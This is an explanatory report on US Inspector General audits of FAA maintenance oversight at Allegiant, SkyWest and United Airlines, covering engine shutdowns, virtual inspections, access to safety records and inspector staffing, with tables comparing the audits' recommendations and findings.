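Allegiant carried about 14 million passengers in 2018 and was growing faster than the industry. In a 2016 investigation based on federal records, the Tampa Bay Times found that Allegiant's planes had made at least 77 unexpected landings for serious mechanical failures in 2015 and were four times as likely to fail in flight as those of other major US airlines. Many of Allegiant's planes were aging MD-80s, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of poor maintenance from that of old aircraft.

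The FAA had closely reviewed Allegiant in 2016, after one of the airline's crews ran low on fuel and declared an emergency near Fargo, North Dakota, where the airport had closed for an air show rehearsal. Among other lapses, the FAA found that Allegiant had not reported an engine shutdown within 96 hours. But an FAA spokesman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that none of the problems were systemic, the most serious category in such reviews.

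Complaints to the FAA's hotline about maintenance at two airlines also helped lead the OIG to narrow its audit to Allegiant and American, according to Hampton's *Review of FAA Oversight of Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2018). The OIG told congressional staff about the change in February 2018. Four more letters from Congress, citing recent media reports about Allegiant, arrived in April, after the OIG had made its decision.

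### The 36 engine shutdowns

In *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety* (2019, report AV2020013), the OIG counted 36 in-flight engine shutdowns in Allegiant's MD-80 fleet since 2011. Shepardson, covering the audit for Reuters, reported that shutdowns forced 21 aircraft to turn back or divert between 2014 and 2018. An MD-80 can fly on one engine, so a crew can usually land safely after a shutdown, but the plane then has no backup engine.

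FAA inspectors had not consistently documented the risks of these shutdowns or correctly assessed the root cause of the maintenance problems. FAA guidance requires inspectors who identify an area of increased risk to document how they are changing their oversight in response, but the auditors found that the inspectors hadn't followed this guidance. Without such a record, a manager reviewing a shutdown can't tell whether anyone acted on the previous one.

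A hypothetical baseline shows why the long record matters. If a fleet like Allegiant's normally had two shutdowns a year, it would have five or more in about one year out of 20 by chance alone, so an inspector who looked only at the past year might reasonably attribute five to bad luck. But over seven and a half years, the expected number would be 15, and the probability of 36 or more by chance would be less than one in 100,000, assuming that shutdowns are independent and equally likely at any time. How unusual Allegiant's 36 shutdowns were depends on how much its MD-80s flew and how often other airlines' MD-80 engines failed. An inspector can only make that comparison with all the events in one place.

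The auditors also found that inspectors had closed six of eight compliance actions before making sure that Allegiant had taken any corrective action. Eight cases are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens. But early closure is especially harmful when a violation recurs, because the next violation looks like a new case, even though it may be evidence that the last correction failed.

The shutdowns continued until July 2018, and the OIG considered the problem resolved only four months later, when Allegiant retired its last MD-80. According to ch-aviation, Allegiant said that safety was at the heart of its operation, that it "vehemently" disputed any implication to the contrary, and that the report concerned past work on a type it no longer flew. That is a reasonable defense of Allegiant's newer Airbus fleet but not of the FAA, whose inspectors could fail to record a growing risk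 on an Airbus in the same way.

### The missing cotter pin and the question of severity

In August 2015, an Allegiant airplane started to lift off too early, and the pilot almost lost control before stopping. The airline's maintenance provider had not inserted a cotter pin, a small pin that keeps a nut from working loose, in a critical part of the flight controls. The OIG said the error put about 30,000 passengers at risk, which would be roughly 200 flights with 150 passengers each.

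FAA inspectors proposed suspending the maintenance provider for 30 days, but regional officials reduced the penalty to a compliance action. The aborted takeoff came two months before the FAA's compliance policy took effect, so the officials presumably applied the policy retroactively.

The Tampa Bay Times had described an earlier cotter-pin error, from 2013. An engine flooded with fuel and raced uncontrollably soon after takeoff from Fargo, and the pilot had to shut it down and return. The contractor, AAR, reported its mistake, and the FAA let AAR and Allegiant review the incident themselves. Allegiant promised not to let the AAR employee responsible sign off on its repairs again. The FAA accepted this and took no enforcement action, although the promise did nothing to prevent other workers from leaving out a pin.

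Under the FAA's Compliance Program, the greatest safety risk comes from an operator "unwilling or unable" to comply, not from a specific event or its outcome. The guidance therefore had no provision for inspectors to consider the severity of a violation's outcome when choosing a response. The OIG argued that potentially catastrophic violations should also lead to stricter oversight.

The FAA's approach has some merit. Whether a missing pin causes a crash depends partly on luck, and a contractor has less reason to report its own mistake, as AAR did in 2013, if it expects to lose its certificate for a month. But the OIG's argument was about what a violation could cause, which depends much less on luck than what actually happened. The FAA requires airlines to consider severity as well as likelihood when they assess a hazard, so it's odd that it didn't tell its own inspectors to consider severity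 when they chose a response. It could do so without resorting to punishment, by keeping its cooperative approach but requiring an inspector to check the correction in person whenever another failure could bring down an airplane.

The FAA did sometimes use enforcement against Allegiant. In June 2019, it proposed a $715,438 civil penalty, alleging that the airline had flown an MD-80 on more than two dozen flights after improper engine maintenance (FAA, 2019). The agency had warned Allegiant in December 2017 against a shortcut for dealing with high exhaust temperatures. The case appears to fit a policy of basing enforcement on willingness to comply, since the airline already knew the FAA's view.

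### The nine recommendations on Allegiant

The OIG made nine recommendations and had closed six of them by December 2020.

| | Recommendation | Status in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make managers check that inspectors track known risks in SAS until the airline has reduced them | Closed 23 October |
| 2 | Monitor whether inspectors meet SAS training requirements | Closed 5 November |
| 3 | Have national evaluation teams tell the local office whether the airline operates at the highest possible degree of safety, and how they decided | Closed 5 November |
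| 4 | Make severity a factor in the choice between compliance and enforcement actions | Open |
| 5 | Create a process for resolving disagreements over how to handle violations | Closed 5 November |
| 6 | Clarify how recurring violations should affect the choice between compliance and enforcement actions | Closed 2 December |
| 7 | Make inspectors confirm that corrections are in place and have fixed the problem before they close a compliance action | Open |
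| 8 | Review training in root cause analysis | Open |
| 9 | Put past compliance actions into SAS so that inspectors can track them | Closed 1 December |

The FAA agreed with eight recommendations and partly agreed with one, which the OIG asked it to reconsider but didn't identify in its summary. The recommendation on severity is the most likely one, because it conflicts with the premise of the Compliance Program and was still open a year later, although the recommendations on confirming corrections and on training were also open then.

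In a statement in WINK News' *Inspector general report says FAA missed safety risks with Allegiant Air* (2019), the FAA said its compliance actions had improved safety and were "generally consistent" with its Compliance Program. Even if that's true, it doesn't answer the OIG's criticism that the program itself left out severity.

### Remote maintenance at SkyWest

SkyWest is based in St. George, Utah, and flies about 580 aircraft for United, Delta, American and Alaska. The OIG decided on its own initiative to audit the FAA's oversight of the airline's maintenance. In its announcement, reprinted in Aviation Maintenance Magazine as *Audit Initiated of FAA's Oversight of SkyWest Airlines' Maintenance Program*, it cited the weaknesses it had found at Allegiant, American and Southwest, and concerns about the FAA's relationship with SkyWest over compliance. It published the results on 28 July 2025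 as *FAA Has Not Resolved Persistent Issues With SkyWest's Maintenance Practices* (report AV2025038).

The main dispute was over "remote return to service". After maintenance, an authorized person must approve an aircraft as fit to fly. Regional jets often develop faults at small airports where the airline has no mechanics, and a remote procedure lets the airline handle some of these faults without a technician on site. This can prevent a cancellation, but the staff who approve the aircraft can't see it in person.

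According to ch-aviation, the auditors found that SkyWest was dispatching aircraft without required inspections, using pilots for maintenance tasks that its manuals didn't approve, and improperly putting off repairs to items on its minimum equipment list. That list sets out which equipment may be out of order on a flight and under what conditions. FAA inspectors told the auditors they were frustrated by delays to their work and worried that the airline's remote maintenance practices could contribute to an accident.

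The local FAA office had been pursuing 32 issues with remote return to service since 2021. By the time of the OIG's analysis, it had resolved 26 through compliance actions and other tools and was still working on six. But the violations continued, and the OIG concluded that the office's efforts "were not effective" (quoted in Aviation News Online's *FAA has not resolved ongoing issues in SkyWest maintenance*). The auditors thought the FAA should have recognized the recurring problems as a systemic hazard, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report Criticizes FAA Oversight of SkyWest*.

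If each correction deals with only one aircraft or one pilot, an office can resolve all 32 issues and find another the next week. Resolving 26 of them, or 81 percent, may therefore look like more progress than it is. To treat the problem as systemic, inspectors might ask how a pilot at a remote airport learns which tasks the manual allows, and who checks that the pilot is right before the aircraft leaves. A good procedure for both could prevent many violations.

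The figure of 32 is a poor measure of how often SkyWest broke the rules, because the rate also depends on how many times it used the remote procedure, which could be a very large number at an airline with 580 aircraft. The evidence against the FAA's approach is that the violations continued after 26 resolutions.

### Letters and database entries that can hide a pattern

Leaders of the local office were directing inspectors to use a method for achieving compliance that was not in FAA guidance. The OIG's summary doesn't name the method, but it was probably sending "General Correspondence letters", since one of the OIG's recommendations was to make sure that inspectors don't use these in place of compliance action letters.

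Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that such departures from guidance can confuse an airline about how serious a risk is. An airline that receives a compliance action letter knows that the FAA has found a violation and expects a correction, but it could mistake an ordinary letter for a routine inquiry. Using ordinary letters may also bypass the FAA's 2022 rule on keeping a compliance action open until the correction has proved effective, because the rule doesn't apply if the office never opens a compliance action.

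The OIG also found that the options SAS gave inspectors for documenting surveillance did not fully match FAA guidance. It recommended that the FAA update the guidance and train principal inspectors to categorize their actions correctly.

A mismatch like this can cause a search to miss repeat violations. In a hypothetical example, inspectors catch SkyWest pilots doing unapproved maintenance six times in two years. The office handles two cases as compliance actions, sends ordinary letters about three and settles one in conversation. Inspectors, unsure which menu option fits, record the last four under different headings. A new inspector who searches SAS for earlier compliance actions, without knowing to check the other headings, finds only two cases and may reasonably conclude that the problem is occasional.

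Inspectors also didn't always review historical data, which Behm said makes them miss opportunities to address root causes. The OIG recommended training inspectors to identify repeat findings and resolve them comprehensively. This should help with inspectors who don't search past records, but it won't help much if the records are incomplete or in the wrong category, so the FAA needs to fix the records too.

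### Late data and turnover in the FAA office

The FAA office had no automated access to SkyWest's safety data and had to request it from the airline. SkyWest answered most requests on time, AirlineGeeks reported, but some took between 60 and nearly 120 days. An inspector looking for a pattern often has to compare several events, so one late answer can hold up the whole comparison. Meanwhile, the airline keeps flying under the procedure in question. (Access to records became a larger issue in the OIG's 2026 audit of United.)

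Turnover among managers of the FAA's SkyWest office made the problem worse. According to Behm, the FAA had no formal process for managing communication and compliance actions when those managers changed. The office lost institutional knowledge, had more trouble communicating with the airline and took longer to resolve violations. Experienced staff can partly make up for a poor database by remembering when a fault has occurred before, but their successors have to rely on the database.

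### The replies of SkyWest and the FAA

In its reply, SkyWest said the OIG had found that oversight by the FAA's local certificate management office (CMO) did not comply with FAA guidance. The airline also said that "over several changes in CMO leadership and personnel", it had taken numerous actions to help the office identify and resolve issues in either side's processes. It praised the national FAA for its "collaborative approach".

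SkyWest's statement is accurate about the FAA, since the OIG criticized the local office and its turnover. An airline can also struggle to satisfy an office whose managers keep changing and whose letters don't make clear what it must do. But SkyWest didn't dispute the three kinds of violation or explain why they continued. Turnover at the FAA might explain why a case stayed open for months, but not why SkyWest dispatched aircraft without required inspections.

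The FAA agreed with six of the seven recommendations and planned to carry them out by July 2026. It partly agreed with the other, which asked for clear procedures for handling significant delays in getting airline data, including a way to escalate them. The FAA replied that its offices work with airlines differently, "making a uniform procedure impractical". Instead, each office would review its own procedures for requesting data and escalating delays, revise them as needed and inform its staff by June 2026.

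The FAA could set a single national limit, such as 30 days before a late request goes to a more senior manager. It could leave the other details to each office, because an office that can log in to an airline's database needs different instructions from one that has to send requests. Under its own plan, the SkyWest office decides when a delay is too long, and that office had already waited almost four months for some data.

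### Which faults returned after five and a half years

Several of the problems at SkyWest resemble ones that the OIG had raised in 2019.

| Problem | Allegiant, 2019 | SkyWest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring problems | Inspectors didn't consistently document the risks of 36 engine shutdowns | Inspectors didn't always identify recurring violations |
| Corrections | Inspectors closed six of eight cases before checking that Allegiant had acted | The office resolved 26 of 32 issues, but violations continued |
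| Disagreements within the FAA | The OIG asked for a process to resolve them | The OIG asked the FAA to reinforce a structured process |
| Records in SAS | The OIG asked the FAA to add past compliance actions | Documentation options didn't fully match guidance |
| Severity in the choice of response | Missing from guidance | Not among the main findings |
| Delays in obtaining data | Not among the main findings | Some requests took 60 to nearly 120 days |
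| Turnover in the FAA office | Not among the main findings | Slowed the resolution of violations |
| Methods outside guidance | Not among the main findings | Leaders directed inspectors to use one |

In November and December 2020, the OIG closed its recommendations on resolving disagreements, responding to recurring violations and putting past compliance actions into SAS (see the first table). The FAA office began pursuing the 32 SkyWest issues in 2021. The recurrence is more troubling because the office's inspectors already had new guidance on repeat violations and a database that was supposed to include past compliance actions, and they still missed repeats. The OIG then recommended more training on repeat findings and a stronger process for resolving disagreements.

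The 2020 changes were national, but they did not prevent the same kind of failure at an office that oversees SkyWest, the country's largest regional airline. They may still have had some effect. The OIG chose both airlines because of signs of trouble, and inspectors elsewhere may have used the new guidance well. Without it, the FAA might have missed even more at SkyWest.

Some of the problems that seem new in 2025 may be older. The OIG looked closely at the FAA's relationship with SkyWest, so it was more likely to notice late data and confusing letters there than at Allegiant. It is also unclear why the main SkyWest findings don't include severity. The FAA may have fixed its guidance, or the auditors may have focused on other parts of the response.

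## United Airlines, 2026: virtual inspections and restricted access to safety records

In February 2026, the OIG reported in *FAA's Oversight of United Airlines' Maintenance Practices Is Hindered* (report AV2026014) that FAA inspectors did many inspections that were supposed to be on-site remotely, because their office lacked the staff or the travel money to send them. Inspectors also told the OIG that they could see United's safety records only under conditions the airline set. Inspectors who can't visit the hangar or keep a copy of the records have to rely heavily on what the airline chooses to show them.

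### Why the OIG chose United

In March 2024, a United plane rolled off a runway after landing in Houston, and the passengers had to evacuate. The next day, another lost a tire on takeoff from San Francisco for Japan, as Yamat (2026) recounted in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires*. An outer panel also came off a 25-year-old United Boeing 737 in flight, according to the aviation news site Paddle Your Own Kanoo in *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon 'Virtual' Inspections* (2026).

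The FAA responded in April 2024 with a special review of United under its Certificate Holder Evaluation Process, and at first barred the airline from starting flights to new cities. It finished the review in October 2024 and said it had found no significant safety issues.

The OIG carried out its own audit from May 2024 to December 2025. Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* describes it as the fifth in a series that began with a request from Congress a decade earlier. The OIG chose United partly because of the 2024 incidents, so the local FAA office may not be typical. The FAA's review covered the airline's condition, while the OIG examined whether that office could see the condition for itself.

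### Inspections that the office should have postponed

An inspector can check remotely whether United has a written procedure for storing parts, but must visit the storeroom to see whether the parts are tagged. If an office lacks the people or money for a visit, FAA policy is for the office to record "resources not available" and postpone the inspection.

Inspectors in the United office often went ahead remotely instead. They told the auditors that their front-line managers had instructed them to. When they couldn't answer a question without being there, they marked it "not observable" in the data collection tool. Broderick explained that the FAA intends this answer for operational obstacles, such as having to evaluate a de-icing process in summer. The OIG called it "improper" to use the answer to complete a virtual inspection.

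A manager who sees "resources not available" knows that the office is short of something and that the inspection is still due. "Not observable" suggests that nobody could have seen the work that day, and the inspection counts as done. If an office uses "not observable" when it could not provide an inspector with a plane ticket, it hides the shortage from the people who could fix it.

The FAA said it had continued inspections virtually to prioritize "surveillance continuity and risk-based oversight, even when faced with resource constraints". In its 2010 audit, the OIG criticized FAA offices for postponing inspections, in one case for four years, and a remote review of the paperwork would have been better than that delay. But an office could get the same benefit without closing the inspection, by remotely answering the questions that require only paperwork and leaving the rest open until someone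 visits.

The FAA could also ask an inspector who works nearer the site. The United office's staff in Houston and San Francisco have the main responsibility for the airline's maintenance program worldwide, according to the FAA's *United Airlines CMO*, so many of their inspections involve a long trip. An FAA program lets inspectors request help from other regional offices. ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, reported that a 2013 OIG review found many inspectors reluctant to take part. Some had no training in the airline's operations, and the process for requesting help was burdensome. An inspector with no United experience could probably still check whether the parts have tags.

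### How many inspections were virtual

Paddle Your Own Kanoo reported that in 2024 the office did about 40 percent of its intended on-site inspections at United's maintenance facilities virtually. The figure excludes inspections that never required a visit. Other accounts of the audit are less specific but consistent with this figure. Yamat wrote that the FAA "sometimes" inspected virtually, and Broderick wrote that inspectors were conducting "many" of their audits this way.

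The auditors also reviewed 33 reports of virtual inspections. In nearly half of them, inspectors had marked at least half of the questions "not observable". If the 33 were typical, just under a fifth of the on-site inspections at these facilities in 2024 left at least half of their questions unanswered. That estimate is rough. The "nearly half" figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points even if the sample were random, so the true share of on-site inspections could easily be an eighth or a quarter.

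In slightly more than half of the 33 reports, inspectors answered most of the questions. Inspectors can evidently collect a good deal of information virtually when the questions suit that format. If the FAA knew which questions those were, it could have inspectors always answer them remotely and save its travel money for the rest.

The inspectors deserve some credit for honestly marking so many questions "not observable", which allowed the auditors to count them. If an inspector had answered "yes" after a video tour or on a manager's assurance, there would be no record that the inspector hadn't seen the item in person. Yamat reported the OIG's warning that inspectors working remotely may miss or misidentify maintenance problems. Such mistakes don't appear among the "not observable" answers, so the 33 reports probably understate how much the inspectors missed.

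### What the risk models leave out

Behm told Congress that virtual inspections could distort the Risk Quantification Models that help the FAA decide what to inspect first, because the models "do not account for the uncertainty risk" of inspecting remotely.

The FAA's priority index counts a lack of recent surveillance as a reason to inspect sooner. If the office had postponed these inspections rather than doing them virtually, the gap would have been visible. If a virtual inspection counts as recent surveillance, it removes the reason to inspect sooner even though no inspector has been to the hangar.

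Behm said only that the practice "could" affect the models. Without the formulas, outsiders can't work out how large the effect is, or whether it has ever sent inspectors to the wrong airline.

### An invented example of unobserved questions

This example is invented, and its formula is much simpler than any the FAA is likely to use. An FAA office scores two airlines by the share of 20 inspection questions that reveal a problem. Eight of the questions concern documents and 12 require a visit. Airline A has four problems, one in its documents and three in its hangar. Airline B has two problems.

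| | Airline A, on site | Airline A, remotely | Airline B, on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Questions "not observable" | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Problems found | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Score if "not observable" counts as no finding | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Score if "not observable" questions are left out | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |

If inspectors visit both airlines, A scores 20 percent and B scores 10 percent, so A gets the next inspection. If the inspector works remotely at A, the inspector misses the three problems in the hangar. When the software counts the 12 unobserved questions as showing no problem, A's score drops to 5 percent and B gets the next inspection, even though nothing at A has improved. The low score also makes another visit to A less likely, so the problems in the hangar may stay hidden for longer.

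Leaving the 12 questions out of the calculation is better. A then has one problem in eight questions, or 12.5 percent, which puts it back ahead of B. But the score is still too low, because the questions that require a visit had problems more often (three in 12) than the questions about documents. Real inspections may well have the same bias, because an airline can tidy its manuals before a scheduled video call more easily than it can tidy a whole hangar.

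Neither calculation shows how little the inspector knows. With one problem found and 12 questions unanswered, A could have between one and 13 problems, a rate of 5 to 65 percent. A model could treat a wide range as a reason to send an inspector. Even without a better model, an office could print the number of unobserved questions next to each score and require a visit once that number passes a set limit.

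(The FAA's models may not count an unobserved question as a clean one. The OIG's criticism, as Behm put it, was that they leave out the uncertainty, and that problem remains even if the software simply skips the question.)

### How inspectors saw United's safety records

An FAA office with too few inspectors could partly make up for it by studying the airline's own data. *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*, a commentary on the audit by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, argued that this was the point of safety management systems from the start. According to the commentary, FAA officials knew that Congress was unlikely to fund enough inspectors to keep pace with the industry, so they planned for inspectors to look for trends in airlines' data and go on site where the data pointed to a problem. If that is right, poor access to the data is at least as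 damaging as a shortage of inspectors.

According to AirlineGeeks, inspectors told the auditors that United did not let them open its SMS records remotely. The airline showed "snippets" of its system in virtual meetings, where inspectors could take notes but not photos or screenshots. They could also view the system at a United facility, supervised by United staff, but couldn't take any records away. Inspectors said these limits, and trouble obtaining documents such as safety risk assessments, made it difficult to oversee the SMS.

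Notes are enough to check a single fact, but not to trace whole cases through an airline's SMS, as the FAA's team did at American Airlines. That team found mismatched causes, which an inspector can catch only by comparing two documents. An inspector is unlikely to do so when the airline decides which part of which document appears on the screen. Notes are also weak evidence if a supervisor questions the finding or the airline disputes it.

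Supervised viewing at a United facility is better than a virtual meeting because the inspector can ask to see the next page. But it may require a trip, and this office was already skipping trips. A shortage of resources led its inspectors to use virtual meetings, where they could see the least.

### The FAA's right to the records

FAA inspectors may request and review an airline's SMS records under certain conditions, but some of those overseeing United apparently didn't know this, as AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* also reported. The OIG blamed the FAA, saying it had not effectively taught inspectors how to access, obtain and manage SMS data.

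The FAA's legal position is fairly strong. The SMS rule requires airlines to keep records of their risk assessments. Section 119.59 of the federal aviation regulations requires the employees who maintain an airline's records to make them available to the FAA, and failure to produce a required record on request is grounds for suspending the airline's certificate. United could argue that letting inspectors read its records under supervision makes them available. The practical dispute is therefore more about copies and remote access than about whether inspectors may see the records.

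AirlineGeeks reported that airlines are reluctant to go further because the law does not categorically protect SMS records from freedom of information requests. United's restrictions fit that worry, since a record that an inspector only views stays with the airline, while a journalist or an injured passenger's lawyer might request a copy in the FAA's files. Carriers can mark SMS data as confidential to indicate that the FAA should withhold it, and federal law protects what they submit voluntarily, but neither measure covers everything.

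The worry is reasonable up to a point. Staff may write less frankly about hazards if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper, and a bland risk assessment is of little use. But even a frank assessment does little for oversight if the regulator can see only parts of it. Congress could resolve much of this conflict by protecting SMS records whether the FAA receives them voluntarily or on demand, though the public would then be unable to see them.

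United declined to comment to Reuters, according to Shepardson. It told the Associated Press that it works with the FAA daily, has its own safety management system, and "has long advocated in favor of providing the FAA with the resources it needs". This statement addresses the findings on staffing but not the inspectors' account of their access to records. In United's favor, some of those inspectors didn't know what they could ask for, and United can't have refused a formal request for a risk assessment if they never made one.

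### Vacancies and workload in the United office

In July 2025, 33 percent of the authorized positions in the FAA's United office were vacant. Turnover was high, and the auditors reported a loss of institutional knowledge.

The effect shows most clearly in the office's inspections of the 22 outside companies that did essential maintenance for United in the United States and abroad. The office had to inspect every company each year, but it failed to complete eight of the 22 inspections (36 percent) in fiscal year 2023 and 13 (59 percent) in fiscal year 2024. The shortage is longstanding. In fiscal year 2003, the FAA office for United left 42 percent of all its planned inspections undone, although that figure covered a much wider range of inspections.

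Only two inspectors oversaw United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026. The retirement is more worrying than the number of engines per inspector, because inspectors check the airline's system for maintaining engines rather than the engines themselves. Losing one inspector would take away half of the office's experience with United's engines, and the OIG warned that the FAA could lose this knowledge if nobody documented it or passed it on.

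United had 521 Boeing 737s, which managers in the FAA office said had the most unplanned events of any aircraft in the fleet. To oversee them, the FAA had two program managers, one for maintenance and one for avionics (an aircraft's electronics), and two assistants. This staffing complied with the FAA's rules, but the OIG judged it "not sufficient to accomplish all required surveillance on the B737", so the office could fill every vacancy the rules allow and still have too few people for these aircraft.

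The auditors found that the shortage had also changed the order in which inspectors did their work. Investigations, accidents and incidents came first, then routine surveillance, then certification if time permitted. Putting accidents ahead of scheduled visits is reasonable, but it means that a series of incidents at an airline, such as United's in early 2024, takes time away from the routine inspections meant to prevent more of them.

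The travel budget was a limit, as were staff numbers. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) listed it among the shortfalls the OIG identified. Hiring inspectors won't reduce the number of virtual inspections much if the office can't pay for their travel.

### How the FAA decides how many inspectors it needs

The FAA uses a staffing model to estimate how many inspectors it needs and where. A 2006 National Research Council study, ordered by Congress, found the agency's earlier methods ineffective, and the FAA introduced a new model in October 2009. In June 2013 the OIG concluded that the new model also couldn't adequately determine where to assign inspectors. The model used "incomplete, inaccurate and outdated data", according to Safety+Health's *FAA should improve safety inspector staffing methods, OIG says*. The FAA also hadn't followed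 all of the Council's advice, which included measuring how well the model worked and winning inspectors' support for it.

Inspectors' support matters because a workload model is only as accurate as the data that staff enter. The OIG also found that FAA regions used different staffing processes, which ARSA said led to "inconsistent and subjective" decisions. The OIG made seven recommendations, including a plan with milestones for correcting the model's data and training for managers in how to use it. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions listed another OIG report on inspector staffing, from August 2021. In 2026, the OIG asked the FAA to reconsider its staffing rules in light of an airline's fleet. The National Research Council had identified a similar problem 20 years earlier.

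A better model would help the FAA distribute its inspectors, but the number of inspectors was also shrinking. The agency hired 338 inspectors in fiscal year 2025 and lost 424, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*, which covered the FAA's latest workforce plan. The FAA planned to hire 351 in fiscal year 2026. If it again lost 424, it would end the year with 73 fewer inspectors.

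The plan projects growth from 4,086 inspectors to 4,888 by fiscal year 2035, or about 90 a year. At the 2025 rate of losses, the FAA would have to hire more than 500 inspectors a year to reach that total. Retaining current inspectors may be easier, and the OIG's concern about workload and culture in the United office suggests the FAA could start by addressing those problems there.

### The 2026 audit of the safety-critical workforce

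In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress told the OIG to check the FAA's plans for its safety workforce. The OIG published the results on 16 September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026), a scathing blog post about the audit, reported that the FAA had no single definition of "safety critical".

The FAA's human resources office kept four classifications. It used "Safety Critical" and "Mission Critical" to decide whom to furlough in a government shutdown. In 2025 it added "Public Safety" and "Mission Support" to decide which employees to exempt from a federal program that paid people to resign. The workforce plans for aviation safety staff used a different set of three categories until fiscal year 2024, switched to the 2025 ones for a year, and then went back. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) puts inspectors and engineers at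 87 percent of its safety-critical workforce. That percentage is hard to compare with the previous year's because that year's plan didn't include the category. An FAA official told the auditors that a common definition "would be welcomed".

The two workforce plans that Congress requires covered 19,862 people, or 44 percent of the FAA's 44,979 employees. No plan covered another 10,808 employees in jobs that the FAA classified as mission critical or public safety, including airport safety inspectors, air traffic managers and some engineers. The FAA said it "only completes workforce plans that are mandated by law". (The blog Bureaucracy Times described the 10,808 as about a quarter of everyone in those two classes, but it may have mixed up the totals, since they are 24 percent of the entire agency.)

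The missing 10,808 have little to do with United, because a plan covers airline inspectors. It is more relevant that neither plan showed gaps in senior positions or identified which skills were lacking. A member of Congress could therefore learn from the plan how many inspectors the FAA has in total, but not that two people oversee United's engines and that one is about to leave.

The auditors also asked how the FAA handles conflicts of interest when inspectors train with companies they regulate. The FAA pointed to its general ethics order and annual ethics training, which don't address such training. An inspector assigned to the 737 may need it to understand the aircraft, so a rule on who may take it and what they may oversee afterward would be more useful than a ban.

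### The six recommendations and the FAA's reply

The OIG made six recommendations in the United audit:

| Subject | What the OIG asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| Virtual inspections | Adopt a policy for deciding when to postpone an inspection |
| Virtual inspections | Have its Safety Analysis Branch help local offices collect and track "not observable" answers |
| Staffing | Reevaluate its staffing rules, taking fleet size and requirements into account |
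| Staffing | Arrange an independent survey of how workload and fleet assignments affect the culture of the United office |
| Staffing | Carry out a plan to address staff shortages |
| Safety records | Teach all inspectors about the protections for SMS data |

The FAA agreed with five of these, according to Broderick and Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines*. AirlineGeeks reported that the FAA agreed wholly or partly with all six, so it presumably agreed in part with the other. It promised to complete its actions by 31 December 2026.

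The FAA replied that it already had an official policy on virtual inspections, but that "additional emphasis and clarity from management" would help inspectors know when to record that resources weren't available. It said it would review its guidance and software and make appropriate changes. This response treats the problem as a misunderstanding, but inspectors told the auditors they had inspected virtually because their managers, who were short of staff and travel money, instructed them to. Clearer guidance would not provide more of either. It would mainly lead inspectors to postpone inspections instead of doing them virtually, which would make the office's records more accurate but its performance look worse.

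The FAA promised "a more systemic approach to strengthen inspector capacity" and other measures to keep staffing high enough for the required surveillance. Readers will be able to check this against the number of vacancies in the United office and the number of maintenance providers that office inspects each year.

The OIG did not ask the FAA to change the Risk Quantification Models in any of its six recommendations. Tracking "not observable" answers should show analysts where inspectors are seeing too little, but the models could still fail to distinguish visits from video calls unless someone uses the new data to correct them. The recommendation on safety records is also limited. An inspector who knows the rules can make a firmer request and reassure United about confidentiality, but the OIG did not ask the FAA to set a minimum standard for access, such as the right to choose which records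 to see or to keep copies.

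## What the audits have in common and how the FAA responded

The OIG has twice described a wider pattern across its audits of individual airlines. On 5 January 2022 it sent the FAA a memorandum, CC2022002, on the themes of its Allegiant, Southwest and American audits. It discussed the pattern again on 6 January 2026 in its legally required annual list of the Transportation Department's top management challenges. By then it had also audited the FAA's oversight of SkyWest, and it published the United audit six weeks after the list.

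### The 2022 memorandum and the 2026 list

According to the summary in the OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), the memorandum's main point was that the FAA had not made sure the three airlines found and fixed the root causes of their violations. The OIG also thought the FAA was "not fully prepared" to judge whether airlines were assessing and reducing their risks effectively, partly because inspectors lacked training and guidance on how to oversee an SMS.

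The OIG called the systemic issues "potential" and accepted that some problems were specific to the local offices. It credited the FAA with working more closely with airlines and suggested that the agency use the findings to assess its oversight as a whole.

In the 2026 list, the OIG wrote that "the recurrence of complex safety issues suggests that inspectors face challenges" in dealing with systemic hazards, as quoted in AIN's *Government Watchdog Cites Safety, ATC Modernization as Top FAA Challenges*. Much of the evidence was old, so the statement does little to show that the FAA's later changes failed. Behm's nearly identical statement to Congress two months later cited the 2022 memorandum, which covers audits from 2019 to 2021, and gave SkyWest as the only newer example. The SkyWest and United audits are therefore the main test of whether the FAA improved after 2021.

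### Eight audits side by side

| Audit | Trigger | Sample | Main failure | Stated cause | FAA reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in transition, 2005 | Airline losses and rapid change | Ten airlines | Inspections didn't keep up with changes | Inspectors couldn't use the oversight systems effectively | Disputed some conclusions, accepted most recommendations |
| ATOS, 2010 | Lapses at Southwest; two congressional committees | 20 FAA offices | Late inspections and poor risk rankings | Too few staff; unclear deadlines | Said inspectors needed the time for higher risks |
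| Regional airlines, 2017 | Request from House members | Regional airlines | Inspectors didn't adjust to growth or distress | Confusing tools without weights | Agreed with all 10 recommendations |
| Allegiant, 2019 | Request from House members; hotline complaints | 36 engine shutdowns; eight compliance actions | Inspectors didn't consistently document recurring risks | Inspectors didn't follow guidance, which also left out severity | Agreed with 8 of 9, partly with 1 |
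| Southwest, 2020 | Hotline complaint | Two main cases; interviews with 46 oversight staff | Inspectors accepted low risk ratings in place of compliance | No guidance on reviewing risk assessments or safety culture | Agreed with all 11 |
| American, 2021 | Request from House members | Random sample of 60 compliance actions | Inspectors accepted untested explanations and ratings | Poor training and tools | Agreed with 5 of 7, partly with 2 |
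| SkyWest, 2025 | The OIG's own initiative | 32 issues with remote maintenance | Violations continued after the office resolved most issues | Departures from guidance; turnover; little use of past data | Agreed with 6 of 7, partly with 1 |
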